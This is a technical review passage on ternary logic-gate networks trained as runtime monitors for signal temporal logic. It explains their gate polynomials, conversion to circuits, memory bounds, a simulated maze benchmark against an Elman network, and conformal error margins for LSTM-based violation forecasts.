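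The three values can be ordered in two useful ways. The truth ordering is the usual one, −1 < 0 < +1, and a gate respects it if raising an input never lowers the output. AND and OR respect it, but NOT does not. The information ordering puts 0 (unknown) below both −1 and +1, and ranks neither of those above the other because they are equally definite. A gate respects this ordering if filling in an unknown input never changes an output that was already definite, which is true of AND, OR and NOT.

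A gate can respect the truth ordering and still output true or false before its inputs determine the answer. For example, a gate that outputs −1 if its first input is −1 and +1 otherwise treats "unknown" as true. If that input later turns out to be false, the output flips from +1 to −1. Such gates may be useful for forecasting, but a cautious monitor has to avoid them.

A two-input gate has nine possible input pairs and three possible outputs for each, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible gates. Of these, 175 preserve the truth ordering, 197 preserve the information ordering, and only 20 preserve both. The 20 include AND, OR, the two gates that pass on one of their inputs, and a gate that returns a definite value only when both inputs have that value. Damera and colleagues also count the complements of these gates among the 20, but this must be a mistake. The complement of AND, for example,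 falls from +1 to −1 when both inputs rise from −1 to +1, so it does not preserve the truth ordering.

### A neuron with nine coefficients

Gradient descent adjusts parameters in small steps, but a logic gate has no such parameters. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) solved this problem for two-valued logic, which has only 16 two-input gates. During training, each neuron computes a weighted average of all 16 gates' outputs, with one learned weight per gate. After training, it keeps only the gate with the largest weight. Three-valued logic has 19,683 two-input gates, so the same method would need that many weights per neuron.

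Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial Surrogate Training for Differentiable Ternary Logic Gate Networks*, found a much smaller representation. Each neuron is a polynomial in its two inputs:

p(x, y) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂y + w₃xy + w₄x² + w₅y² + w₆x²y + w₇xy² + w₈x²y²

It has nine coefficients, and a gate's truth table has nine entries, so each table corresponds to exactly one polynomial. Higher powers would add nothing, because x³ = x when x is −1, 0 or +1. The polynomial for AND, as Matheu, Damera and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks*, write it, is

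½(x + y + xy − x² − y² + x²y²)

Its values can be checked by hand:

- At (+1, +1) the bracket is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the polynomial gives +1.
- At (+1, 0) the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0, so it gives 0.
- At (+1, −1) the bracket is 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −2, so it gives −1.
- At (0, −1) the bracket is −1 − 1 = −2, so it gives −1.

All four match the table. Between these points the polynomial is smooth but no longer equals the smaller input. At (½, ½), for instance, it gives about 0.41 instead of 0.5.

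Training minimises the sum of the ordinary error on the labels and a weighted term called the commitment loss. The commitment loss evaluates each neuron at the nine input pairs and penalises the squared distance from each result to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1. The penalty is 0.01 for a result of 0.9 and 0.25 for a result of 0.5, which is halfway between two allowed values. The weight on this loss starts near zero, so the neurons can initially take any shape, and grows during training until they are close to real gates. The network also clips each polynomial's output to the range from −1 to +1.

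Rounding every entry to the nearest legal value then gives a logic circuit, but it can reduce accuracy even in a network without a loop. In the earlier paper on feedforward networks, Damera and colleagues classified small images from CIFAR-10. At 512,000 neurons, the trained ternary network was 52.1 percent accurate, compared with 52.5 percent for a two-valued one. Rounding lowered the ternary network's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and left the two-valued network's unchanged. At 96,000 neurons, rounding lowered the ternary network's accuracy by 14.1 points.

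The same paper argues that the value 0 makes up for this by marking the doubtful cases. The two-valued circuit was more accurate on four of five simple two-dimensional tasks, by 4.7 to 18.8 percentage points. On one of these four, the ternary circuit was right on 98.1 percent of the test points in its most confident half, while the two-valued circuit was right on 91.8 percent of all test points. But this comparison lets only the ternary circuit drop hard cases. The two-valued circuit also decides by counting votes from many output neurons, so narrow votes could have marked its doubtful cases in the same way.

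### The recurrent cell

The monitor adds a memory to these gates. At each step the cell receives the current values of the predicates, p(t), and its own previous state, h(t−1), which is a row of S memory cells. Several layers of two-input gates process them together and produce the new state and the verdict:

(h(t), y(t)) = F(p(t), h(t−1)), with h(0) = (0, …, 0)

This is the same kind of loop as in an Elman network, except that F consists of gates instead of weighted sums and tanh. The initial state is also interpretable here, because a row of zeros means that nothing is known yet. During training the values in the loop can be anything between −1 and +1, but after conversion they can only be −1, 0 or +1.

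### Why rounding fails in a loop, and what replaces it

In a loop, a small rounding error at one gate recurs at every later step. Suppose a trained neuron updates a memory cell by multiplying the old value by 0.45. Its truth-table entries are −0.45, 0 and 0.45, which all round to 0, so the converted cell loses its value after one step. If the factor is 0.55, the entries round to −1, 0 and +1, and the converted cell keeps its value indefinitely. The two trained neurons behave almost alike, with the stored value fading over a few steps in both, so neither converted cell matches its original. A real cell is more complicated, but the example shows that the best rounding for each gate separately can be wrong for the whole circuit.

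Damera and colleagues therefore convert the network by trial, using a method they call trajectory distillation. They first run the trained network on a set of recorded trajectories and round its outputs to get a reference verdict for every step. They then round each gate separately to get a first circuit. Working back from the output to the input, they try every permitted gate in each position and keep the one that makes the circuit's verdicts disagree least with the reference. They repeat this sweep until it brings no improvement, usually after three to seven rounds. The process is certain to stop because the disagreement can never increase, but the final circuit may be one that only changing two gates at once would improve.

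The circuit's guarantees depend on which gates it can use. Circuits limited from the start to the 17 non-constant gates that respect both orderings lost too much accuracy, so the first phase permits all 172 non-constant gates that respect the truth ordering. A second phase replaces each gate with one of the 17 if doing so lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. In the finished circuits, between 76 and 86 percent of the gates were among those 17.

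Rounding each neuron separately does not always ruin a recurrent circuit. In *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Bührer, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained a two-valued recurrent gate network to translate English into German, then kept the most likely gate at each neuron. Its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 5.00 to 4.39, and its word accuracy fell from 30.9 to 27.7 percent. The network had about 1.5 million gates, so perhaps no single gate mattered much, whereas the monitors have a memory of only 11 to 15 cells. A BLEU score of 5 is also very low, so the score had less room to fall.

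Damera and colleagues prefer truth-respecting gates in the loop because they make its behaviour more stable. A theorem by Alfred Tarski implies that, for any constant input, such a circuit has at least one state that it would never leave, but it may never reach one. For example, two memory cells that swap their contents at each step respect both orderings, but if one holds +1 and the other −1, they alternate forever.

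### Two recipes for the labels

The training labels come from the robustness of complete trajectories. Because the circuit outputs only −1, 0 or +1, the labels require rounding, and Damera and colleagues compare two ways to do this. The first computes the formula's robustness from the real-valued predicates and then rounds the result. The second rounds each predicate and then computes the formula from the rounded values.

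For example, suppose the specification is "always clear within the next 3 steps" and the margins are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 on a scale from −1 to +1. The robustness is 0.3. If the first recipe counts anything above 0.2 as definite, its label is +1. If the second recipe rounds each margin to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1, the margins become +1, +1, 0 and 0, and the label is 0. Damera and colleagues prove that the second recipe can turn a definite verdict into "unknown" but never into its opposite. They present the choice as a trade-off between accuracy with the first recipe and caution with the second.

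However, the order of the two operations makes no difference if both recipes use the same threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 in the example, all four rounded margins would be +1, and so would both labels. The order makes no difference for any formula, because robustness is computed using only minima, maxima and sign changes. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so rounding the minimum gives the same result as taking the minimum of the rounded values, and the same is true of the maximum. If the threshold is symmetric around zero, rounding before or after a sign change also gives the same result. The two recipes can therefore differ only if they use different thresholds, so the trade-off is about how wide to make the "unknown" band.

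Both recipes also use future values. At step t the network has received only the first of the four values in the example, so under either recipe it has to guess the other three. Damera and colleagues write that the second recipe never requires a verdict that the network's inputs cannot support, but this is true only if the inputs include every value in the formula's window.

### What happens when an input disappears

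For circuits in which every gate respects the information ordering, Damera and colleagues prove two guarantees.

The first is that if all inputs and all memory cells are unknown, all outputs are unknown. Suppose a gate with two unknown inputs returned +1. Filling in the inputs must not change a definite output, so the gate would be a constant that returns +1 for every pair of inputs. A gate that is not constant must therefore return 0. Every gate in the first layer then returns 0, so the second layer also receives only zeros, and so on up to the output.

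The second guarantee is that hiding an input never flips a verdict. When an input is hidden by replacing it with 0, each gate in the first layer outputs either the same value as before or 0. The same holds for every later layer, because its inputs are also either unchanged or 0. The final verdict is therefore either unchanged or "unknown".

Damera and colleagues state this for a single step with a fixed memory, but it extends to whole runs. The new state is also an output of the circuit, so hiding an input can only turn a memory cell to 0 or leave it with the value it would otherwise have had. The next step then starts from a state with the same or less information, and the argument applies again. No verdict in the run flips, no matter how many readings fail or when.

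In an Elman network, by contrast, whether a verdict flips depends on the weights. Training the network on runs with missing readings may help, but it does not remove this dependence.

A circuit can have both guarantees and still forecast badly, because they cover missing inputs but not future events. For example, a monitor for "always safe within the next 3 steps" could simply output the current value of "safe" as its verdict. Its only gate respects both orderings, and it correctly outputs "unknown" if the sensor fails, but it also reports "satisfied" one step before a collision.

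They also do not prevent needless abstention. Suppose a robot uses its front sensor when it drives forward and its rear sensor when it reverses, and a circuit computes "path clear" as

(front AND forward) OR (rear AND NOT forward)

If both sensors report a clear path but the direction is unknown, each bracket is 0 and so is the result, although the path is clear in either direction. Circuit designers call this a hazard. Adding "OR (front AND rear)" removes it here. Every two-valued function has a hazard-free circuit, but Ikenmeyer and colleagues prove that for some functions with small circuits, every hazard-free circuit is exponentially larger. They also prove that deciding whether a given circuit has a hazard is NP-complete, even with one unknown input. Kleene's tables have the same kind of trouble with "eventually goal, or eventually not goal."

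Finally, the proofs require every gate to respect the information ordering. If even one gate on the path to the output treats "unknown" as true, hiding an input can flip the verdict. The trained circuits contain such gates, so the next section describes experiments that measure how often their verdicts flip.

### Why the memory needs a delay line

The simplest memory for an "always" formula is a single cell that the circuit updates with the rule "new state = input AND old state", which Damera and colleagues give as the recurrence for "always". AND returns the smaller of the two values, so a cell that starts at 0 can never reach +1, and once an input is −1, the cell stays at −1.

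This is how a monitor should behave for "always safe" without a deadline. But it is wrong for "always safe within the next 3 steps", because the monitor should report success after four safe steps and should stop counting a violation once it has left the window. The matching rule for "eventually", which uses OR in place of AND, has the opposite fault and can never report a violation.

A delay line with three cells solves the problem. The cells hold the last three inputs, and at each step every value moves along by one cell. The output is the AND of the current input and the three stored inputs. The table shows both circuits on the same inputs.

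| Step | Input "safe" | Single cell with AND | Delay line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 9 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The delay line's verdict at step 4 is about step 1, when the window began, so the circuit is the exact monitor from the first section that gives its verdicts three steps late. It needs only AND gates and gates that pass an input through, all of which belong to the 20 that respect both orderings. More generally, Damera and colleagues point out that AND, OR and delay lines are enough for the temporal operators of STL, as long as any NOT applies directly to a predicate, before its value enters the memory. An exact monitor is therefore still possible with the restricted gates, but it is harder to find by training. Of the 197 gates that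 respect the information ordering, 121 return "unknown" whenever their first input is unknown. In a loop that starts at "unknown", such gates tend to keep the memory empty.

### How many memory cells does a formula need?

Designers usually choose the size of a recurrent network by trying several. Damera and colleagues instead calculate the number of memory cells from the formula. Their bound, B, follows these rules, where w = b − a + 1 is the number of steps in a window [a, b]:

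- A predicate needs no cells, and "not" adds none.
- "And" and "or" add up the cells of their two parts.
- "Always" and "eventually" add w cells to those of the formula inside them.
- "Until" adds 2w cells to those of its two parts, because it needs one delay line for each.

For "safe until goal, within 5 steps", the window [0, 5] contains 6 steps, so B = 2 × 6 = 12. Damera and colleagues state as a theorem that any cell of this type needs at least B memory cells to compute the monitoring function for a formula. In their experiments, they gave each network exactly B.

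The delay line above is a counterexample to the theorem. "Always safe within the next 3 steps" has a window of 4 steps, so B = 4, but three cells were enough because the current input doesn't have to be stored. Hardware designers have long known this. *Monitor Circuits for LTL with Bounded and Unbounded Future*, by Finkbeiner and Kuhtz, describes a circuit for a formula with horizon H that stores H past values of each proposition and reads the present one directly from the input. In *Runtime verification of embedded real-time systems*, Reinbacher, Függer and Brauer (2013) build "since", the past-time counterpart of "until", with 2b − 1 cells. For b = 5 that is 9 cells, against 12 under the rule for B. For "safe until goal, within 5 steps", leaving out the present values reduces the number from 12 to 10.

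A monitor only has to remember what can affect its future verdicts, although the proof sketch assumes that it needs a delay line storing each recent input. In the "always" example, future verdicts depend on three numbers: the last input, the minimum of the last two inputs and the minimum of the last three. None of these can be larger than the one before it, so only ten combinations are possible, compared with 27 for three separate inputs. Two cells can represent only nine states, so the monitor needs three.

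A circuit can also store these minima directly, in cells m₁, m₂ and m₃:

- m₁ becomes the current input.
- m₂ becomes the current input AND the old m₁.
- m₃ becomes the current input AND the old m₂.
- The output is the current input AND the old m₃.

This needs only one layer of gates, so the circuit also falls below Damera and colleagues' lower bound on the number of layers, which is 2 for this formula.

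The gap can be much wider for longer windows. With a window of w steps, the minima have w(w + 1)/2 possible combinations. For w = 100, there are 5,050 combinations, which 8 ternary cells can represent, while B = 100. Such a compact code would need gates outside the restricted vocabularies, and the proof sketch does not argue that the restriction rules out the code.

A different argument does rule it out for circuits made only of information-respecting gates. Suppose every input is +1 and the memory starts at "unknown". Damera and colleagues show that under a constant input the memory of such a circuit can only gain information, and that it stops changing once a step adds nothing. An exact monitor must output "unknown" for the first w − 1 steps and "satisfied" at step w, so its memory must keep changing until then. Each change settles at least one more cell, so the circuit needs at least w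 − 1 cells, and the delay line shows that w − 1 are enough. B is therefore too high by one for a simple "always" with such gates, and can be far too high without the restriction. The trained circuits do not meet this restriction, since not all their gates respect the information ordering.

The bound also describes the memory needed by a monitor that waits for the whole window before giving an exact verdict. The trained network has to answer at once and forecast the rest of the window, and the memory that helps with this depends on how the robot moves. B may be a sensible starting size, but other sizes still need testing.

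### Building the network without training

In their follow-up to the recurrent monitor, Matheu and colleagues show how to write down a gate network for a formula directly. They take a trajectory of fixed length and expand each temporal operator into its steps, so that "always" becomes a chain of ANDs and "eventually" a chain of ORs. They then move every NOT down to the predicates. Where a window extends beyond the end of the trajectory, they insert the constant "unknown". For example, after three observed steps, "always safe within the next 3 steps", judged from step 1, becomes

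safe₁ AND safe₂ AND safe₃ AND unknown

The three-valued verdict is −1 if any of the three steps was unsafe and 0 otherwise. The resulting network consists only of AND, OR, NOT and constant "unknown" gates and reproduces the verdict exactly. It has no memory, so a longer trajectory needs a larger network. It also makes no forecasts.

Matheu and colleagues use it for control instead of monitoring. Their planner adjusts a robot's movements by gradient descent to make the formula true. With one input unknown, the AND polynomial reduces to ½(x − x²), which rises to 0.125 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. A planner that increases this output would therefore push a nearly true predicate away from true. The calculation also weakens the claim, made in the paper on the recurrent monitor, that a loop of truth-respecting gates preserves the truth ordering everywhere between −1 and +1. The finished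 circuit preserves this ordering, but the polynomials used in training do not.

The network treats each predicate as a random value with a probability of being true, false or unknown. It passes two numbers through every gate, the mean m and the mean of the square q. The mean alone can't distinguish a value that is certainly unknown from one that is equally likely to be true or false, because both have a mean of 0, but their mean squares are 0 and 1 respectively. The probability that the formula is satisfied is then (m + q)/2.

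The formulas for m and q assume that a gate's two inputs are independent, but often they are not. If p is true or false with equal probability, "p AND p" is true with probability 0.5, but the method gives 0.25. In the paper's worked example, two of the predicate values also appear twice. When values repeat like this, the probabilities are approximate, but the verdict is exact once all the predicate values are fixed.

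In simulation, the planner took 4.7 minutes to find a movement for a robot arm to pick up an object, show it to a scanner and drop it in a bin, with a calculated probability of 0.9998. In a second task, the arm successfully sorted objects from a conveyor belt, replanning at every step and switching to another bin when a person reached into the first one. Each replanning took 2.4 to 3.5 seconds, but a time step was only 0.05 seconds, so the method is still far too slow to replan at every step on a real arm.

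## The maze test: logic circuit, exact evaluator and plain recurrent network

Damera and colleagues compared their three-valued circuit with an Elman network and an exact evaluator that had only the observations so far. They used recorded runs of a ball moving through a simulated maze. At every step, each monitor had to judge whether a formula about the next five or six steps would hold. The Elman network was the most accurate on average, slightly ahead of the better of the circuit's two versions. When the researchers hid one predicate, the less accurate version of the circuit reversed its verdict least often.

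### The ball and its controller

Damera and colleagues took runs from the largest point maze in D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour for training agents without live trial and error. They perturbed these runs and simulated the physics again to get new ones. They kept 816 trajectories of 20 steps each, chosen so that the labels "satisfied", "violated" and "unknown" were all well covered.

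A planner and a controller moved the ball, without a learned policy. According to *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), the planner lays out waypoints to a randomly chosen goal, and a PD (proportional-derivative) controller steers the ball from one to the next. The controller is a fixed formula that pushes harder the farther the ball is from the waypoint and brakes according to its speed. The planner involves no training either. The Farama Foundation's tutorial on recreating the data, *PointMaze D4RL dataset*, uses Q-value iteration, which calculates the best move from every square of a known grid. *Large* (Perez-Vicente), which describes a newer recording from this maze, gives the same method, with random noise added to the ball's actions to vary its paths.

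A ball that steers steadily towards the next waypoint is probably easier to forecast than an agent following a learned policy. The perturbations add some irregularity, but the researchers chose what kind. D4RL also contains recordings that would have suited the purpose better. In AntMaze, a trained policy walks a four-legged robot through mazes with the same layouts, although the same planner still supplies the waypoints. For several other simulated robots, Fu and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning, stopped training early, and recorded what the policy did.

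### The formulas and the scores

The monitors receive up to five predicates, each scaled to lie between −1 and +1: "at the goal", "safe", "moving", "heading towards the goal" and "approaching the goal". The six formulas have a common core, in which one condition must hold until another becomes true, and this must be so from each of the next few steps. Two of them are enough to show the range of results:

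- "Head to goal": always within the next 3 steps, (heading until at the goal, within 3 steps).
- "Approach goal": always within the next 2 steps, ((heading or approaching) until at the goal, within 3 steps).

"Until" is slightly stricter here than in the standard definition, because the left condition must still hold at the step when the right one becomes true. Suppose the ball heads for the goal throughout, reaches it at step 4 and stays there. Judged from step 1, "approach goal" holds, because step 4 is within three steps of steps 1, 2 and 3. If the ball arrived at step 5 instead, the formula would fail, because step 5 is four steps from step 1. The horizon of "approach goal" is 2 + 3 = 5 steps, and that of "head to goal" is 3 + 3 = 6.

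Damera and colleagues trained the circuit separately on each of their two kinds of labels. In the table, "late rounding" means rounding the robustness, and "early rounding" means rounding the predicates. The circuits had 11 to 15 memory cells, depending on the formula, and the Elman network had the same number of hidden units.

| Monitor | "Approach goal" | "Head to goal" | Mean of six formulas |
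|---|---|---|---|
| Exact evaluator, past observations only | 43.7% | 45.4% | 38.2% |
| Circuit, late rounding | 76.7% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Circuit, early rounding | 76.6% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| Elman network | 76.5% | 73.4% | 71.4% |

On "approach goal", the late-rounding circuit beats the Elman network by 0.2 percentage points. This is effectively a tie, since the difference would be only about 33 of 16,320 verdicts even if all 816 trajectories had served as test data. Damera and colleagues count it among four formulas on which this circuit matches or beats the Elman network. The circuit loses by more on the other two formulas. It is 5.7 points behind on "head to goal" and, judging from the means, roughly four points or more behind on the other, which adds a requirement to approach or move within 3 steps.

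The two circuits lose on "head to goal" for different reasons. Converting the early-rounding network into fixed gates lowered its accuracy on this formula from 77.9 to 55.4 percent. Its mean accuracy across all six formulas fell from 72.1 to 64.0 percent, mostly because of this formula and one other. The late-rounding network scored 67.7 percent on "head to goal" both before and after conversion, so its deficit must come from an earlier stage.

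One possible explanation is the rounding of the circuit's input. "Head to goal" uses two predicates, and the finished circuit receives each as −1, 0 or +1, so it can distinguish only nine situations at each step. A ball just outside the goal and a ball across the maze may give it the same input. Damera and colleagues call this rounding a bottleneck and propose encoding each predicate in several ternary digits. If the Elman network received the unrounded values, as such networks normally do, it had more information to forecast from.

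### What the exact evaluator lacks

The exact evaluator scores poorly because it has to give a verdict when only one of the six or seven steps that the formula covers has occurred. That step is sometimes enough to establish a violation. For example, a ball that is neither heading for the goal nor approaching it has already violated "approach goal". But the evaluator can never establish satisfaction from one step, because all six formulas also place requirements on later steps.

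The score also depends on how the evaluator handles the missing steps. It uses software from *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), which computes the robustness for all steps of a signal at once. For each step, the software makes a copy of the signal, masks everything outside the formula's window, and takes the minimum or maximum of what remains. Where the window runs past the end of the signal, it fills the gap with a value the user chooses, such as the last observed value or a large negative number.

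These choices produce quite different monitors. Repeating the last value amounts to assuming that the ball will stay as it is, so the evaluator reports "approach goal" as satisfied only when the ball is already at the goal. If the evaluator instead fills every gap with a large negative number, it reports all six formulas as violated at every step. An evaluator that abstained until the formula was settled would differ from both.

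The same choice affects the labels. In a 20-step trajectory, the windows of the last five or six steps run past the end, so 25 to 30 percent of the labels depend on how the missing values are filled in. If the last value is repeated, the label at step 20 depends only on the values at step 20, so forecasting it requires no knowledge of the future.

The scoring also gives an evaluator little credit for abstaining correctly, because "unknown" has two meanings in this comparison. In the labels, it presumably marks steps where the robustness is within 0.2 of zero, meaning that the complete trajectory only narrowly satisfies or violates the formula. For an exact monitor, it means that the future could still go either way. If the ball is on its way to satisfying the formula by a wide margin, an exact monitor should answer "unknown", but the label is "satisfied", so the scoring counts an error.

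### Waiting, guessing and forecasting

An exact evaluator that could wait five or six steps would be right every time, because the late-rounded labels come from the same calculation. It would often need less time. For "approach goal", judged from step 1, the wait depends on what the ball does:

- If the ball is neither heading for the goal nor approaching it at step 1, the verdict is "violated" immediately.
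- If it is at the goal on steps 1 to 3, and the condition on the left of "until" also holds, the verdict is "satisfied" at step 3.
- If it passes through the goal at step 2, turns back towards it, and has still not returned by step 6, the verdict is "violated" at step 6.

The learned monitors answer up to five or six steps sooner, but about three in ten of their verdicts are wrong. Whether the earlier answer is worth the errors depends on how quickly the robot can react and how much harm a false alarm does. A robot that needs two steps to brake may gain nothing from a warning six steps ahead, and could use a monitor that waits for three more observations. A learned monitor that waited would presumably be more accurate, since it would have less to forecast. The experiment measures only the two extremes, an immediate answer and, by implication, a full wait.

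The exact evaluator's score of 38.2 percent is also a weak baseline for judging the forecasts. With three labels, at least one must cover a third or more of the steps, so always guessing the most common label scores at least 33.3 percent on any formula. The exact evaluator scored below that on two of the six formulas, with 29.9 and 30.1 percent. Beating it by more than 30 points is therefore little evidence of how much of the future a network has learned to predict.

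A constant guess may score considerably better than a third, because one selection of trajectories is unlikely to balance the labels for all six formulas. One formula requires the ball to stay active (heading for the goal, approaching it or moving) until it is at the goal or safe. Damera and colleagues mention that "unknown" is relatively sparse among the late-rounded labels. If this formula had no "unknown" labels, the best constant guess would score at least 50 percent, and the late-rounding circuit's 71.7 percent would be at most about 22 points better than guessing, although it is 38 points better than the exact evaluator.

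Another simple forecast would be to repeat the current values. A ball heading for the goal now will usually still be heading for it on the next step, particularly under a PD controller. If this rule reached 65 percent, either trained network would have only a small advantage.

### Hiding a predicate

The circuit's main claimed advantage is its behaviour when inputs disappear. To test this, Damera and colleagues replaced one predicate at a time with 0 and measured what they call verdict preservation, the share of steps on which the verdict did not switch between "satisfied" and "violated".

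A stricter measure, lattice compliance, compares the verdict from each set of visible predicates with the verdict from every larger set that contains it. The smaller set's verdict must either be "unknown" or match the larger set's. There are five comparisons at each step with two predicates and 211 with five.

| Monitor | Verdict preservation | Lattice compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit, late rounding | 91.7% | 85.4% |
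| Circuit, early rounding | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Elman network | 91.3% | not measured |

Hiding a predicate reversed the late-rounding circuit's verdict on 8.3 percent of steps and the Elman network's on 8.7 percent. So the late-rounding circuit, the version that comes close to the Elman network in accuracy, is hardly any steadier. Hiding a predicate reversed the early-rounding circuit's verdict on only 3.3 percent of steps, and this circuit preserved more verdicts than the Elman network on five of the six formulas. The exception was "approach goal", where it preserved 88.7 percent and the Elman network 92.8 percent.

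Neither measure means much without an abstention rate. A monitor that always outputs "unknown" would score 100 percent on both, and so would one that always outputs "satisfied". The early-rounding circuit scored 100 percent on both for "head to goal", the formula on which its accuracy fell to 55.4 percent. After conversion, the circuit may follow a steady and useful rule, or it may give the same answer most of the time. Measuring how often it gives each verdict when all predicates are visible would distinguish the two.

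On the formula about staying active, Damera and colleagues found that the early-rounding circuit abstained more as they hid more predicates, always abstained when all five were hidden, and never reversed a verdict. This is the intended behaviour. But the late-rounding circuit never abstained on the same formula, and neither did the Elman network. Damera and colleagues think the late-rounding circuit didn't abstain because "unknown" was scarce in its training labels. If so, the circuit's behaviour under sensor loss depends on training, as it does in an Elman network.

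The maze test would benefit from scoring abstentions separately from errors, as Damera and colleagues did in their earlier paper on classification. Suppose 100 steps all have definite labels. One monitor is right on 70 and wrong on 30. Another is right on 60, wrong on 5, and abstains on 35. The first has higher ordinary accuracy, 70 percent to 60, but it makes six times as many errors, and many operators would prefer the second.

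### Was the Elman network a fair opponent?

The Elman network was trained only on late-rounded labels, while the circuit had a version for each kind. The fairest comparison is therefore with the late-rounding circuit. The Elman network is slightly more accurate than that circuit, and the two are practically equal in verdict preservation. The early-rounding circuit has a larger lead in preservation, but it differs from the Elman network in both its gates and its labels. An Elman network trained on early-rounded labels might also have become steadier, since it would have had more training examples labeled "unknown".

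Its training also did not teach it to treat 0 as a missing value. A common remedy is to hide inputs at random during training and to add a second input for each predicate that indicates whether the reading is present. Damera and colleagues mention hiding inputs at random but report no network trained that way. They also report no LSTM or GRU, so they compared the circuit only with the weakest of the usual recurrent networks.

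Matching the hidden size does not make the comparison fair. The number of memory cells was set by counting the delay lines that a circuit would use, and there is no reason an Elman network should need the same number of units. With 12 hidden units, two inputs and three outputs, it has only 219 adjustable weights, far fewer than the Elman networks that Pert and colleagues trained. But one real-valued unit can in principle store the contents of more than one ternary cell, so the matching may also have put the circuit at a disadvantage. Choosing the best size for each design on validation data would avoid the problem.

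Damera and colleagues reply that the circuit's behaviour follows from its structure wherever every gate respects the information ordering, whereas training can only encourage an Elman network to behave the same way. This is correct, and it is an advantage for anyone who has to certify a monitor. But only 76 to 86 percent of the gates in the finished circuits respect both orderings, and the operator receives only the final verdict.

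This kind of guarantee covers a verdict only if every gate the verdict depends on meets the condition. In six layers of two-input gates, a single output can depend on as many as 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 gates. Even if 80 percent of the gates comply, most outputs will probably depend on at least one that doesn't, and the proof doesn't cover those outputs. Reversals or unsupported verdicts do occur in the lattice results, in 7 percent of comparisons for the early-rounding circuit and 15 percent for the other.

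A better argument for the circuit does not require every gate to comply. The circuit has a finite number of states, so a computer can check all of them. For "head to goal", two predicates and 12 memory cells have 3¹⁴ combinations of values, or about 4.8 million. The largest circuit, with five predicates and 15 cells, has about 3.5 billion, which is still manageable. Checking them all would show whether hiding an input can ever reverse a verdict, and would list every case in which it does. The same check is impossible for an Elman network because its hidden units are real-valued, so proofs about it need the more computationally intensive methods that Hosseini and colleagues use.

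### What a fairer test would contain

A fairer test would train every network on both kinds of labels and score them all against the same labels. It would include an LSTM and a GRU, with and without randomly hidden inputs during training, and repeat each training run with several random seeds. Lattice compliance should then be measured for every network, since it uses only the visible inputs and the final verdicts, and a network trained on three labels has the same three possible verdicts as the circuit. Damera and colleagues consider the measure inapplicable to an ordinary recurrent network because its internal values have no information ordering, but the measure does not use those values.

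Many of the 816 trajectories are variations on the same original runs, so a random split could put near-copies of the test trajectories in the training set. Keeping all variations of a run on the same side of the split would prevent this. The test data should also include an unselected sample of runs, because the experiment's even mix of labels hides how many false alarms a monitor would raise when violations are rare.

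The untrained baselines should include the best constant guess, a forecast that repeats the current values, the exact evaluator at every delay from zero to six steps, and a monitor that uses a model of the ball's movement. Han, Li and Yin (2026), in *Model predictive online monitoring of dynamical systems for nested signal temporal logic*, develop such a monitor, which raises an alarm when a violation has happened or has become inevitable. It handles formulas with one temporal operator inside another, as in all six maze formulas. For example, if the ball must reach a goal two metres away within 3 steps but can cover at most 0.2 metres per step, the monitor can report a violation at once with no risk of error. Some of the trained networks' apparent forecasts may be physically certain in this way, and comparing the networks with such a monitor would separate these from guesses.

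The results should give the abstention rate, false alarms and missed violations for each monitor and delay, first with all predicates visible and then with some hidden. Finally, the runs should come from a learned policy. AntMaze would be a convenient start because it keeps the maze layouts and the planner but replaces the PD controller with a trained policy. A change in the monitors' accuracy would then show how much harder the agent is to forecast.

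## Forecasting violations with an LSTM and a calibrated error margin

The networks in the maze test learned to output verdicts directly. About three in ten of these were wrong, and the networks gave no measure of how far to trust each one. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) instead use an LSTM to predict the agent's next states, an ordinary evaluator to compute the formula's robustness on the observed and predicted states together, and a statistical method called conformal prediction to supply an error margin. To their knowledge, this was the first predictive monitor to offer formal guarantees for LSTM forecasts without assumptions about how the runs are distributed.

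The robot with the distance sensor shows how the first two parts work. It must stay at least 0.5 metres from any obstacle "always within the next 3 steps". At step 2 it is 1.4 metres away. Suppose the LSTM predicts distances of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 metres for the next three steps. The predicted robustness is the smallest margin, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The actual distances are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.3 metres, so the true robustness is −0.2. The forecast was too optimistic by 0.5, and a monitor that relied on it would have reported "satisfied" three steps before a violation.

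### Computing the margin

Conformal prediction estimates how large such errors usually are. It needs a set of complete runs, called calibration runs, that played no part in training the LSTM. For each one, the developer computes the predicted robustness minus the true robustness, so that a positive number means an over-optimistic forecast. The developer then sorts these errors from smallest to largest. With K calibration runs and an allowed error rate δ, the margin C is the error at position

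p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration runs and a 5 percent allowed error, p = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest error. The monitor reports "satisfied" only if the predicted robustness is greater than C. If C is 0.4 in the robot's case, the prediction of 0.3 is not enough, and the monitor withholds the verdict.

The rule works because, if the new run comes from the same source as the 99 calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error is therefore at least 95 percent. A finite margin requires at least 19 calibration runs. With 19, p = 19 and the margin is the largest error observed. With 18, p is still 19, which is more than the number of runs, so the margin is infinite and the monitor can never report "satisfied".

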